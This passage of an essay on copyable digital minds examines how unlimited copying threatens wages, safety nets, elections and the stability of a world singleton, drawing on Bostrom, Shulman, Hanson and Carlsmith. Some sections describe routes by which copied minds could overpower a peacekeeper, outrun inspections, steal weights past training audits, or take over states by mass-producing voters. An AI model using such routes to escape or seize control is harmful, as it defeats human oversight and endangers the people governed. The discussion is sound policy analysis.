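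Deletion would also keep a family's values fixed. The family can test a saved state until they know exactly what its loyalties are, then delete each copy made from it before experience changes those loyalties. Members who trust one another this much could avoid excess copying and so keep the profits from an improvement. Competition among unlimited copies would otherwise eliminate those profits. Other inventors would need patents and police to protect their improvements from piracy.

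An ordinary self-interested lawyer would try to escape rather than be deleted. Shulman thought that enough people might accept deletion. He cited a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Others might see deletion as a soldier sees death in battle, with the added comfort that another copy will carry on their projects. If wages only covered the cost of running a mind, a slightly more productive family of copies could outbid the others for hardware, and minds that insisted on their own survival could no longer afford to run. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would come to dominate the market unless a singleton controlled the evolutionary pressure.

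Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping values shared takes a lot of resources. He observed that values tend to be well integrated within a single brain, team or firm, but much less so across a species or a nation. He doubted that a mind's values are stored in a separate file that a family could keep the same everywhere. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may also drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Even people who want the same things can coordinate badly.

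Hanson also thought that always going back to one saved state would slow innovation. A copy who specialises in shipping contracts learns things that a copy in divorce law doesn't, and there may be no way to merge the two. A family that keeps only the best all-rounder will be worse at shipping contracts than a family that keeps the specialist. And since evolution has already selected humans strongly for loyalty to their teams, he suspected that increasing loyalty further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

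Hanson's main alternative was contract. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, including that a life ends when its owner can no longer pay for it. Society already needs property rights to stop unrelated minds from robbing or enslaving one another, and Hanson thought applying them within families too would add little to the cost. He granted that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that they would therefore coordinate a bit better. But he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

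Hanson's reply works better against civilisation-sized superorganisms than against Shulman's claim that superorganisms of some size would make up most of the population. A thousand medium-sized families could make up that majority. The contracts also have to be enforced if a copy who agreed yesterday to be deleted tonight changes her mind this afternoon, whereas Shulman's volunteers need no enforcement. Hanson expected some selection for minds who accept such deals peacefully, though probably much less than a superorganism would require. So both men expect a population that is calmer about its own deletion than people are today, but they disagree about how much calmer.

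Neither of them shows what the surviving minds would want to achieve. A superorganism needs members who put its aims above their own lives, but those aims could be endless growth or preserving piano music. Shulman therefore recommended choosing and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence.

### Can patient minds keep up?

The best argument against worrying about selection is that a mind with almost any long-term goal has reason to gather resources first and use them later, so competition need not favour minds that want nothing but growth. Suppose the piano player sees that her family of copies is shrinking as a share of the population. She stops playing, works eleven hours a day and copies herself as fast as her rivals do, and every copy intends to play again once the competition ends. Her family now grows as fast as one that never cared for music, so its share stops falling.

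The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) with a contest between a utilitarian trying to fill the universe with happiness and a machine trying to fill it with paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the very end, and then make happy minds instead of paperclips.

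Fast copiers benefit from starting early. If everyone else matches them from the first round, they stay at 1 per cent of the population. If the others take 20 rounds to match them, the fast copiers reach about 6 per cent and stay there.

Even in a race to settle other galaxies, where a tiny difference in speed adds up over billions of years, minds that want to build concert halls could nearly keep up. Their probes could carry instructions to build the halls after the race for hardly any extra weight. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a billion, it would be five light years behind, about the distance from the sun to the nearest star, after a journey of five billion light years. In an endless universe, the faster probes would still win eventually. But in ours, the expansion of space puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end, and the minds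 that waited can then build their concert halls.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. Parents who hire a security guard, for example, direct the guard's labour according to their own values, for the sake of their children. In the same way, the contract lawyer could rent unconscious modules to do all her work and spend the fees on conscious minds who enjoy music. The modules would have replaced her as a worker, but the fees would still serve her values. Bostrom's outsourcing future becomes a catastrophe only if nobody sets aside part of the profits for minds that can enjoy them.

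*Should we expect the future to be good* critiques a 2013 post in which Christiano had already gone further. He argued that if each generation creates the next according to its own values, the people who care most about the future will have the most influence on it. Digital minds could pass on their values exactly, whereas human parents can do so only roughly. Selection would then favour patience, and patient people may well care about others. The critique concludes that whether the future will be good is deeply uncertain, because so many unknown factors will shape it.

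### Where the argument fails

Christiano concedes that selection changes some values. People who mostly care about their own next few years would lose influence to those who plan for the next thousand. Many good things in life, such as playing the piano, are also difficult to postpone. If they are put off until the race ends, and the race lasts a million years, the minds alive in the meantime get only work.

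Patient minds also need to earn more than their running costs if they are to save. A mind who earns exactly her running cost can make as many copies as her rivals, because lenders will pay for the hardware, but all the profit goes to the owners of land, energy and machines. Her copies could make up half the population without any of them being able to afford more than their running costs. Patience therefore protects the values of people who own capital far better than those of people who live on wages. Even among owners, Bostrom expected a free-rider problem. A million people might each want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own savings would make almost no difference, and would spend the money on something else.

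Values also have to last through many rounds of copying. If 1 per cent of the piano player's descendants lost interest in music in each round, and nobody regained it, only about 37 per cent would still want to play after 100 rounds. Assadi thinks advanced AI systems could prevent such losses, since they need not age, can store their values with error correction and can return to an earlier state if their goals drift. Bostrom suggested that before altering herself, an emulation could appoint a copy as overseer, with the power to undo the change. These methods would probably work for a mind in storage. A working mind faces Hanson's problem, because resetting her also erases what she has learned on the job, while a rival who doesn't care whether her values drift can keep what she learns.

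A decent mind can't adopt some strategies without defeating the purpose of being decent. Carlsmith mentions competitors who are willing to lie and steal, and strategies that involve suffering or tyranny. If terrified lawyers were the most productive, someone who wanted a world without suffering could keep up only by creating billions of them. She could promise to treat their successors well, but that wouldn't help the lawyers who had already lived. Copying makes this problem particularly serious because the copies used to compete are themselves minds.

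Carlsmith considers minds with "locust-like" values the hardest case. They want to grow and consume as fast as possible and have no plans for afterwards. In an ordinary race, all the runners can gain from an agreement to slow down and waste less, but locusts would gain nothing from one. If burning a whole galaxy would get them to the next galaxy 1 per cent faster, they would burn it, and anyone who wanted to use it for something else would have to waste as much or fall behind. Carlsmith leaves open how realistic such minds are and how much speed they would gain from the burning.

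How long the patient minds must keep racing depends on whether they can defend what they win. If attack is easier than defence, they can never stop building weapons, because the locusts will keep building them. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him confidently that defenders will have the advantage in space, but he is less sure. Bostrom thought that eudaemonic minds might survive even a general war by joining the winning coalition, particularly if mind-scanning let allies bind themselves permanently. But he considered this a wasteful and risky way to get the security that a singleton could provide directly.

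If a minimal singleton protected property, patient minds would not need to race for anything they already own. Fast copiers could then gain only by trading or by reaching unclaimed resources first. But someone would still have to decide what legally counts as property. Bostrom warned that non-eudaemonic minds might influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Where every mind has a vote, the minds that copy most could do this without stealing anything.

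## Which narrow mandates copying would threaten

A minimal singleton has reason to act on low wages or a population full of fast copiers only if they stop it from doing its job, even though they would matter a great deal to the people living with them. Whether they do depends on its mandate, and three singletons with increasingly broad mandates illustrate this. A *peacekeeper* prevents war and stops anyone from becoming its rival. A *protector* does the same and also guards persons and property against violence, theft and fraud. A *steward* does all of this and also stops competition from destroying what its members value. These names and categories are only an aid to analysis. They don't come from Bostrom, Hanson or anyone else in the debate, and real proposals mix them. The night-watchman ASI is roughly a peacekeeper, while the watchman on an interstellar probe is a protector that also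 forbids astronomical suffering.

### When numbers become power

Copies threaten a peacekeeper when they share an aim, can act together, and control something that can do damage, such as robots or other people's computers. A billion copied contract lawyers looking for clients aren't a threat, because they have no weapons and compete with one another. Hanson also argued, against Shulman, that even minds with identical values may coordinate badly.

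Shulman described how a government could copy one saved state of a digital mind billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. It could replace each copy after a short period of work, before its loyalties could drift. A dictator today depends on thousands of officers, any of whom might refuse an order, but with copies he would have to win over only one mind.

Such an army would be hard to deter. In Shulman's example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. To ordinary people that means a 90 per cent chance of death, but to a superorganism it would be close to normal turnover, because it could replace the losses as soon as it had new hardware. Bostrom and Shulman add that laws usually work by threatening individuals with punishment, which would do little to deter minds willing to sacrifice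 themselves. The law might have to threaten the group's goals or the minds' creators instead. They also point out that conquest would be more profitable, because killing a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who replaces its digital minds and leaves the hardware intact takes the production over.

A state could also gain control without attacking anyone. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow may be more likely than an early war, since coercion becomes easy once one side is overwhelmingly stronger. If two states start equally strong, and one doubles its strength every month while the other takes two months, the first will be 64 times as strong as the second after a year. It may then rival the peacekeeper without having broken a law against war.

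### Can a singleton be toppled from inside?

Bostrom's 2004 paper contains a more general argument that even a peacekeeper must regulate copying. He imagined a war that ends with a permanent alliance among the winners, which would in effect be a singleton. Bostrom argued that even without outside competitors, the alliance could be sure of lasting only if it regulated its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. Its population would still be evolving, and might evolve into one that overturns the agreement. The alliance would need a coordinated policy to prevent this, which he thought would "presumably" involve changing which minds multiply fastest.

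The argument is attractive because it assumes little about the mandate. A singleton can't carry out any mandate after losing power. But how a changed population would take that power away is doubtful.

Population growth alone doesn't weaken a singleton whose tax revenue grows with the economy, because it can use that revenue to hire copies of its enforcers. In the production example used earlier for wages, the population grew a thousandfold, output grew a hundredfold, and the wage fell to a tenth. Before the change, a tax of 1 per cent of output would have paid for 15 enforcers per thousand minds. It would still pay for 15 per thousand afterwards, because revenue per mind and the wage would both have fallen to a tenth.

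The newcomers could also take over the singleton's own offices, depending on its form. In a world republic, fast copiers who became half the electorate could elect a government that shares their values. A self-enforcing moral code would be even more vulnerable, since only the people who follow it enforce it. A machine with fixed goals would be much safer, as would an agency that Shulman's method keeps staffed from one saved state. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong only for singletons that take their direction from their inhabitants. Unfortunately, the forms that could most safely ignore copying are also the least accountable to the people they govern. Shulman warned that his method could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

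### Watching instead of limiting

A peacekeeper might not need to limit the number of digital minds if it could spot a challenge in time. Bostrom's writing gives this some support. In the same paper, he noted that a singleton need not forbid novelty and experiment, since it could step in later if something turned malignant. *What is a Singleton?* suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, and it doesn't list population limits among them.

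The peacekeeper would have to inspect often. Suppose it has 100 million enforcers, and 1,000 rebels double their number every day by copying themselves. The rebels would outnumber the enforcers after 17 days. Monthly inspections may therefore come too late, but weekly ones would find at most 128,000 rebels.

The rebels would also need computers to run on. If all the world's computers could run at most 100,000 emulated people, as Restrepo's figures implied, an army of 100 million would need a thousand times the world's capacity, and nobody could build that in secret. But in a world that already had enough computers, the rebels could delete 100 million emulated lawyers and run soldiers on the same hardware. The total number of minds wouldn't change, so a cap on numbers wouldn't prevent this. Knowing what the large data centres are running is therefore more useful for keeping the peace than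 limiting how many minds they run.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem, the sale of poisons. He argued that the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but people also buy it for useful purposes. He therefore proposed that sellers record each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would barely inconvenience honest buyers but make it much harder for poisoners to escape detection. A register of large groups of copies would work the same way. Mill also warned that governments easily abuse the power to prevent crime, because they can claim that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. A peacekeeper that limited copying because copies might one day rebel could limit private meetings for the same reason.

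People might find a singleton that only monitored them harder to live with than a limit on copying. Shulman calculated that a government could assign one trusted copy to watch every other resident. He also proposed that states that distrust each other could contribute copies to joint inspection teams, whose members could each raise the alarm independently. The teams would send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and would regularly return to a saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets.

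Watching would come too late if a single running instance of some AI system could overpower the peacekeeper, so the peacekeeper would have to stop anyone from starting one. Under the night-watchman proposal, the peacekeeper audits training runs for this reason, but a thief who steals the finished weights doesn't need to train anything. The audits would have to cover copying as well, at least for the few systems this dangerous. The peacekeeper therefore needs only a narrow ban on starting certain minds and can let people copy digital lawyers freely.

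### Lower wages are not theft

A protector has more reasons to intervene, but low wages aren't obviously one of them. Suppose a rival's copies bring a human lawyer's wage down from 200,000 a year to 40,000. She loses as much as if someone stole 160,000 from her every year, but the copies take nothing she owns. They only offer her clients a cheaper service, and she never owned her clients' future fees. On the work she was already doing, her clients save exactly as much as she loses.

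Economists call the first kind of harm a violation of property and the second a pecuniary externality, a harm that occurs only through prices. A strict protector that forbade the second kind would have to forbid much more than copying, because law schools, immigration and software that drafts contracts also lower lawyers' fees. Every seller would have a claim against every new competitor, and protecting one person's income would mean stopping other people from using their own labour and machines as they wish.

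Mill defended this distinction. He wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, but that the losers have no right to be spared it. Society should step in only when the winner has used force, fraud or treachery. Later in the same chapter, however, he took the opposite view on population. He argued that in a country that is overpopulated or close to it, having more than a very few children is "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour" because it lowers wages.

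The two passages are consistent because Mill's state has a broader role than the protector. In his view, society has jurisdiction over an act that harms others, but whether it should forbid the act depends on the general interest. He thought that competition usually serves that interest and that large families in a crowded country do not. A state that weighs the general interest could reach the same verdict on copying as on large families. A protector that only enforces rights could not, unless workers have a right to a particular wage.

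The protector can still do a lot for people who own things. *Superintelligence 18*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, repeats his point that humans would do well if they had some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and trickery, and didn't multiply too much themselves. The protector guarantees only the second condition. A human with no capital might starve even if nobody had violated her rights.

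A protector could argue that poverty leads to theft, and that limiting copies is cheaper than policing billions of desperate minds. This might be true, but Mill distrusted this kind of preventive reasoning, and it would justify limits only if better policing cost more than limiting copies.

### When every copy is a person

Once each copy counts as a person with rights of her own, the protector has a reason to regulate some copying, because it becomes a crime against the copy. Bostrom and Shulman compare digital piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. Since someone could imprison a mind inside a private computer unnoticed, they want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house one. This would forbid copying a lawyer against her will but wouldn't stop a willing lawyer from making a billion copies of herself.

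Property is a harder case. Suppose the lawyer rents machines for a month, starts a thousand copies on them and can't pay for a second month. If the owner may switch the machines off, a thousand people lose their lives, but if he may not, she has taken his machines by filling them with people. Hanson would let the copies agree beforehand that their lives end when the money does, and in *Shulman On Superorgs* he observed that farmers have long faced starvation when their land didn't yield enough. A gentler solution is to pause the copies and store them. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that storage might reasonably take about 0.1 per cent of the budget for running them. Somebody would still have to pay for storage for as long as it lasts.

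So a protector of persons does have a reason to ask, before a copy starts, who will pay for her. That reason has nothing to do with other lawyers' wages, and it doesn't limit how many copies someone can make if they can pay for them all.

A stricter protector might ask whether the copy will have a good life. Mill thought that creating someone without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" was a crime against that person. Bostrom and Shulman likewise want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. They don't think consent is a sufficient safeguard, because one unusually compliant mind could make enough copies of itself to form an enormous exploited underclass.

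Under such a rule, wages matter because they affect the copies' own lives. Suppose a decent life requires an income of twice what it costs to run a copy. In the earlier wage model, with a set to one third, copying would have to stop at an eighth of the population that open competition would produce. The protector would be limiting the population without granting workers a right to high wages. But it would also have to decide how much income makes a life worth starting, and Hanson's lawyer, who might gladly exist on less, could reasonably object.

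### Protecting what members value

Whether copying threatens a steward's mandate depends on whether the selection argument is right. If it is, minds that care only about growth will keep multiplying faster than the others can. The piano players' share of the population then shrinks every round, and it stops shrinking only if the two groups grow at the same rate. The steward can help the piano players copy faster for a while, but eventually everyone would be growing at top speed and resources would run out. So at some point the steward has to make fast copying slower or less profitable.

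A steward could limit copying with a tax instead of counting minds. In the earlier example, the workaholic lawyer earns 10 per cent more than her piano-playing rival. If both spend everything they earn on copies, a tax of about 9 per cent on the workaholic's spending would make their families grow equally fast. A steward that accepts the selection argument is committed to limiting copying somehow, but not to any particular method.

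The case for limits fails if the argument behind it does. Patient minds may copy as fast as their rivals and enjoy the proceeds later, or fast copiers may lose their advantage as they crowd into the same trades. Members may also care only about keeping what they have, not about their share of the whole, in which case a protector is enough. In any of these cases, a limit would prevent good lives and useful work without protecting anything. Even if selection does change the population, on Bostrom's view the steward would need to restrain only minds that reduce the resources available to those it is meant to protect.

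Nobody knows which of these cases is the real one, so a steward might prefer to wait and measure. In the earlier 48-week example, the fast copiers reach 5 per cent of the population after about 17 weeks, 31 weeks before they reach half. A rule that took effect at 5 per cent would leave some time to act. It would work only if the steward could recognise a fast copier and the rule were in place before the electorate changed.

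The steward must also decide whose values it protects. If every new copy becomes a member, the fast copiers' wishes count as much as anyone's, and they want to copy. Bostrom and Shulman object to unregulated evolution partly because it would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. That objection assumes that those who were there first have some special standing, and a steward's mandate would have to make this assumption explicit.

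### Winning votes by making voters

Copying becomes an urgent problem for even a narrow mandate if that mandate promises every person an equal vote. In *Robot rights rule* (2015), the legal scholar Ryan Calo asked which right we would take away if a sentient machine claimed the right to copy itself and its copies then asked for representation. In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), he imagined an AI that makes 10 million copies of itself every second. If all the copies could vote, they would outnumber humanity in about 14 minutes.

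Much slower copying would be enough to decide most elections. Suppose a state has a million voters, and 60 per cent of them support a law. Its opponents need 200,001 more votes to win. If one opponent makes copies of himself, and their number doubles every day, they can supply those votes in 18 days. If a copy costs 100 a year to run, running that many for a year costs about 20 million, which is very little for control of a state. The net cost may even be zero, since the wage model predicts that copies will earn at least their running cost.

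The copies would have to vote as their maker wants. They start out with exactly her opinions, and although they might change their minds over several years, a single election may be enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large digital majority would be entitled under democratic principles to control the whole system, including transfer payments and property rights. If a protector takes instructions from such an electorate, a legal vote could remove its power to protect property.

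Equal votes don't strictly require limits on copying. According to Bostrom and Shulman, once someone can manufacture loyal supporters for any cause, a society has to restrict this or change the rule of one vote per person. A constitution could make a copier share her vote with her copies, or put some rights beyond the reach of any majority. Bostrom and Shulman also consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would remove much of the reason for making them. These measures leave people free to copy, but they give similar minds unequal political power.

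The same technique could make a constitution more secure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the arrangement, including its protections for humans and animals. But whoever chose which minds to create would also have decided future elections, so it is hard to call those elections free, even if people who approve of the constitution may welcome the outcome.

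### An income floor for everyone who arrives

An income floor is even more sensitive to copying, since each new member costs money. Suppose a state has a million members and a fixed budget of 10 billion a year, so each member receives 10,000. A human needs 5,000 a year to survive, a digital mind needs 100, and copying doubles the membership every month. The table shows the yearly payment each member would get if the budget stayed fixed, and what the state would have to spend to keep paying each member 10,000.

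| Months | Members | Equal share of the fixed budget | Yearly cost of paying 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 2 million | 5,000 | 20 billion |
| 2 | 4 million | 2,500 | 40 billion |
| 4 | 16 million | 625 | 160 billion |
| 6 | 64 million | 156 | 640 billion |
| 7 | 128 million | 78 | 1,280 billion |

After one month, the payment is barely enough to keep a human alive. In the seventh month, it falls below the running cost of a digital mind. Bostrom argued that a guaranteed minimum income with unlimited reproduction would go bankrupt very quickly even with "stellar" economic growth, and the example supports his claim. Doubling the budget every year would delay the payment's fall to digital running cost by less than three weeks.

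The copies could also work and pay taxes. Suppose the state produces 50 billion a year at the start, and output grows with the number of workers as in the earlier production formula, with a = 1/3. The cost of paying everyone 10,000 still grows faster than output. That cost equals the state's entire output once the population has grown 125-fold, which takes about seven months.

A floor also gives people a reason to copy. Lenders would otherwise stop funding new copies when the wage fell to running cost, but with a floor, even a copy who never works brings in 10,000 a year and costs 100 to run, a profit of 9,900. Copying would continue until the payment and the wage together just covered running cost. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting claims on transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

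The state could give the money to whoever would benefit most instead of dividing it equally. But 5,000 keeps either one human or fifty digital minds alive for a year. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a rule giving equal weight to equal benefits would send the money to the minds that are cheapest to run, because the same money could buy a year of life for one of them or a day for a human.

Human populations could also exhaust a safety net if they grew faster than the economy for long enough. But a group that doubles every twenty years, as the Amish have, would need 140 years for the seven doublings in the table, so a government can leave the problem to its distant successors. With copying, the safety net may fail before the next election after it is introduced. This is why Bostrom and Shulman hold that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than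 the very long run".

A state could instead let people copy freely but deny the copies the income floor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that protecting the floor requires some combination of unequal treatment and restrictions on digital reproduction. Denying copies the floor is unequal treatment, and if they are persons with the same needs as everyone else, it creates a class of people who are poor because of how they came into existence.

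Restrictions can seem discriminatory too, since no liberal state limits human births in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. At one every five minutes, one parent would have about 105,000 children in a year. They expect that human societies would soon restrict this, perhaps through bonds or quotas. If such rules would be fair to humans, similar rules could be fair to digital minds. Mill thought that a state could legitimately forbid even an ordinary couple to marry until they showed that they could support children, although whether it should do so depended on local circumstances.

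The comparison works well against the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't show that a singleton has to make the rules. If the singleton's mandate includes no income floor, copying can't bankrupt it, and the problem falls to whichever states have promised such a floor.

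## Whether the limits can be left to lower-level institutions

A state that has promised its members an income floor can pass a law limiting copying within its borders without a singleton. But it is difficult to keep the limit in place while other states allow unlimited copying.

### How selection returns among polities

Bostrom argued that such local limits would fail. Suppose a polity restrains its fast copiers, or taxes them to support residents who spend part of the day playing the piano. Unless the policy maximises total output, the polity produces less than it could, and rivals that pursue only output grow faster. Selection then acts among polities instead of among the minds inside the polity. The restrained polities eventually become insignificant, disappear or repeal their limits. A singleton has no rivals to outgrow it, even if it is less productive, so Bostrom concluded that only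 a singleton could control evolution.

Suppose polity A limits copying. It holds 99 per cent of the world's resources, and they grow by 5 per cent a year. Polity B has no limits. It holds 1 per cent and grows by 50 per cent a year, which is close to the growth rate of the world's computing capacity between 2007 and 2023 on Restrepo's figures. B draws level after n years, where:

99 × 1.05^n = 1.5^n, which gives n = ln 99 / ln(1.5/1.05) ≈ 12.9

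| Year | A's resources | B's resources | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 126 | 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 161 | 58 | 26% |
| 13 | 187 | 195 | 51% |
| 20 | 263 | 3,325 | 93% |
| 26 | 352 | 37,877 | 99% |

By year 13, A has almost twice what it started with, so its people may not feel they have lost anything. But B is now as strong as A, and 13 years later it is about a hundred times as strong as A. The timing depends heavily on how fast B grows. If B grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would need about 99 years to catch up. If it doubled every month, like the economy in *The Age of Em*, it would need less than seven months.

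A's government can do this calculation too. If it repeals its limits in year 5 and then grows as fast as B, B's share stays at 6 per cent. If it waits until year 10, B's share stays at 26 per cent. A government that expects to repeal its limits eventually therefore has a reason to repeal them at once. Bostrom pointed out that this kind of foresight could immediately produce a result that selection alone would take a long time to produce.

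Bostrom feared that more crowded societies of digital minds would win out even if their members lived worse, and the spread of farming is a precedent. Assadi describes how farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the foragers they displaced, but over thousands of years they took over nearly all the land, an outcome most people would probably not have chosen.

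### What a limit costs the polity that has it

Bostrom's argument assumes that restraint makes a polity weaker. The production formula used earlier for wages shows when this is true. In a polity without limits, copying has driven the wage down to running cost. If a = 1/3, the polity uses two thirds of its output to keep its minds running, leaving one third for growth or weapons.

A neighbour with the same land and energy stops copying at an eighth of that population, so each mind earns twice its running cost. The neighbour produces a quarter as much as its rival. It has half as much to spare if its minds live on their running costs alone, and a quarter as much if they spend their whole wage on themselves. No smaller population would leave more to spare than unrestricted copying does, because each extra mind adds to the surplus until it produces only what it costs to run, which is where copying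 stops. A limit that keeps wages above running cost therefore weakens a polity, as Bostrom assumed.

Competition between states would favour a limit that stops subsidised copying. If a state pays an income floor to every newcomer, people keep making copies that cost more to run than they produce. A state that caps copying before that point has a larger surplus than one that pays the same floor without a cap. Competition would favour abolishing the floor even more than capping copying.

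In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson likewise expected that the most common regulations would be ones that give a jurisdiction a competitive advantage, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation. A minimum wage for ems would be a competitive disadvantage. The higher it rose above the market wage, the more eager business people would be to evade it by running hidden copies of themselves, and stopping them might require draconian enforcement.

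### When global law fixes the shares

Bostrom compared a world without a singleton to one whose singleton steers evolution. A minimal singleton could take a middle course, leaving evolution alone but changing what polities can gain by outgrowing one another.

Suppose global law fixes the shares of land, energy and materials, so that A always governs 99 per cent of them and B governs 1 per cent. B's population can still grow by 50 per cent a year, but the new minds have to share B's 1 per cent. After 13 years B has nearly 200 minds for every one it had at the start, and each has about a 200th of the resources that a mind in B originally had. B's growth therefore leaves its own members with less but takes nothing from A's members.

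B does become stronger for a while, because more minds can produce more from the same land. If both polities start with wages at ten times running cost, as in the earlier example, B's output can grow a hundredfold before its wage falls to running cost, which takes about 17 years. B then produces as much as A would if A had not changed. But B's output can't grow any further, and B needs two thirds of it to keep its minds running, while A needs only about 7 per cent of its own. In an emergency, A could therefore spend nearly three times as much on defence as B. B's ceiling would rise if its huge population also invented better technology and kept it secret. Hanson noted in 1994 that knowledge seems to grow faster when there are more people.

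The law only works if B can't take A's land, so the singleton must first secure borders, which is already part of any peacekeeper's job. B's investors might also try to buy the land. They could offer a very good price, since in the example an acre eventually produces a hundred times as much in crowded B as in A. Such sales need not upset the arrangement as long as the land stays under A's law whoever owns it, just as a French farm stays under French law when a foreigner buys it. The singleton therefore has to fix which polity governs a territory but can leave ownership to the market.

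### Territory that nobody owns yet

Fixed shares of existing territory are worth little if most territory is still unclaimed. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models this case. Colonists spread from star to star, and whoever lands first owns the place. Each colony uses local resources to build probes that try to found further colonies, and it can build many probes or fewer, faster ones. If a family of colonies at the frontier were growing in number, it could give up some of that growth for speed and reach the next stars before its rivals. The families at the front are the ones that have given up all such growth, so on average only one of the probes each colony there launches survives to found another.

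Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal behind. Whatever the first colonists valued, those at the frontier would eventually be the ones who put everything into speed. He assumed that colonies differ in their values, make their own decisions and can't enforce claims to empty stars. He found the last assumption plausible because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

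It is uncertain whether the fire would burn everything. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Probes that travel much further need few generations, and *Space races* suggests that competition might then lead to different strategies. In 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Hanson whether only the borders between competing regions would feel the pressure for speed, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on any larger scale.

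The race between A and B could start within the solar system. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so B could leave all of A's land alone and still end up with nearly all the energy in the solar system. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, for this reason, existing territorial arrangements are not a stable framework, and that a society with access to space could quickly dwarf one without it. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty. Bostrom had already observed that minds that value leisure might claim some new territory, but that faster competitors would eventually take the rest.

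No single polity can solve this, so the singleton must. It could give each polity a fixed share of any new territory regardless of who arrives first, for example 99 per cent to A and 1 per cent to B. B would then gain nothing by racing. The rule would fit a narrow mandate, since Bostrom's definition already gives a singleton control over how territory is allocated, and the night-watchman proposal includes preventing premature claims to space. The rule also sets no limit on how many minds B creates.

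### Minds and organisations that cross borders

Digital minds can move much more easily than people because, as Hanson noted, an upload could travel long distances over ordinary communication lines. If A forbids the contract lawyer to copy herself, she can send her saved state to B, start a thousand copies there and have them serve her clients in A. No one would have broken A's limit on copying, but the fees of A's other lawyers would fall anyway. A's clients would save money, and A as a whole might be richer, so its government could compensate the lawyers. If it wanted to protect their fees instead, it would have to stop its residents from buying legal services from B.

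A would also have to keep B's minds from moving in, since they could earn ten times as much in A. Turning them away could be hard to defend if they were poor through no fault of their own. But A can keep them out without the singleton's help, as long as the singleton doesn't guarantee free movement or free trade between polities. If it did, every polity would in practice have the copying rules of its most permissive neighbour.

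The singleton's own constitution could also undermine local limits. Suppose a world assembly gives every mind one vote, A's population stays constant, and B starts with 1 per cent of the world's minds. If B grows by 50 per cent a year, it has a majority in the twelfth year. A global payment to every mind would likewise send more money to B each year. The singleton can avoid both problems by giving votes and money to polities in fixed proportions. Each member of a crowded polity would then have less voting power and receive less money, which is a real drawback, but the singleton's voting and payment rules would not require anyone to limit copying.

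Organisations that operate in many states are harder for any one state to control. Suppose a hundred states each let a person make up to 1,000 copies. A family of copied lawyers could have 100,000 members without breaking any state's law, and a state that expelled its branch would remove only 1 per cent of them. Bostrom and Shulman expect that groups of selfless copies could use this spread to withstand the actions of any one state. They also point out that better coordination at a lower level can weaken coordination at a higher one, as when firms form a cartel and resist the regulation that would break it up.

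States could respond by sharing their registers and counting a family's copies together. Some states would refuse because they profit from hosting the family. The remaining states could still enforce their limits at home. The singleton would need to intervene only if the family became strong enough to threaten the borders or the allocation of territory.

### Does competition between states ruin their laws?

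Economists and lawyers have argued about a similar problem for decades. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that competition between local governments can improve them, because people move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best. He assumed that people have many towns to choose from and that one town's choices don't harm another. In 1988 Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab modelled towns that compete for investment and whose residents care about pollution. Under fairly strict assumptions, the towns choose the right pollution standards, since residents weigh the wages a factory brings against the pollution it causes. But if a town has to tax capital to raise revenue, it attracts more capital by setting its standards too low.

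The legal scholar Richard Revesz used such models in 1992 to criticise the claim that American states would race to the bottom on pollution without federal standards. He argued that federal standards wouldn't end such a race even if it existed, because states could compete in other ways, such as lower taxes or weaker workplace safety rules.

His point also applies to copying. If a singleton capped the number of instances, polities could run their existing minds faster. Hanson told io9 that running an em twice as fast would cost about twice as much, so one mind at a thousand times the usual speed could do the work of a thousand minds at the usual speed for about the same money. B could therefore keep outgrowing A without making more copies.

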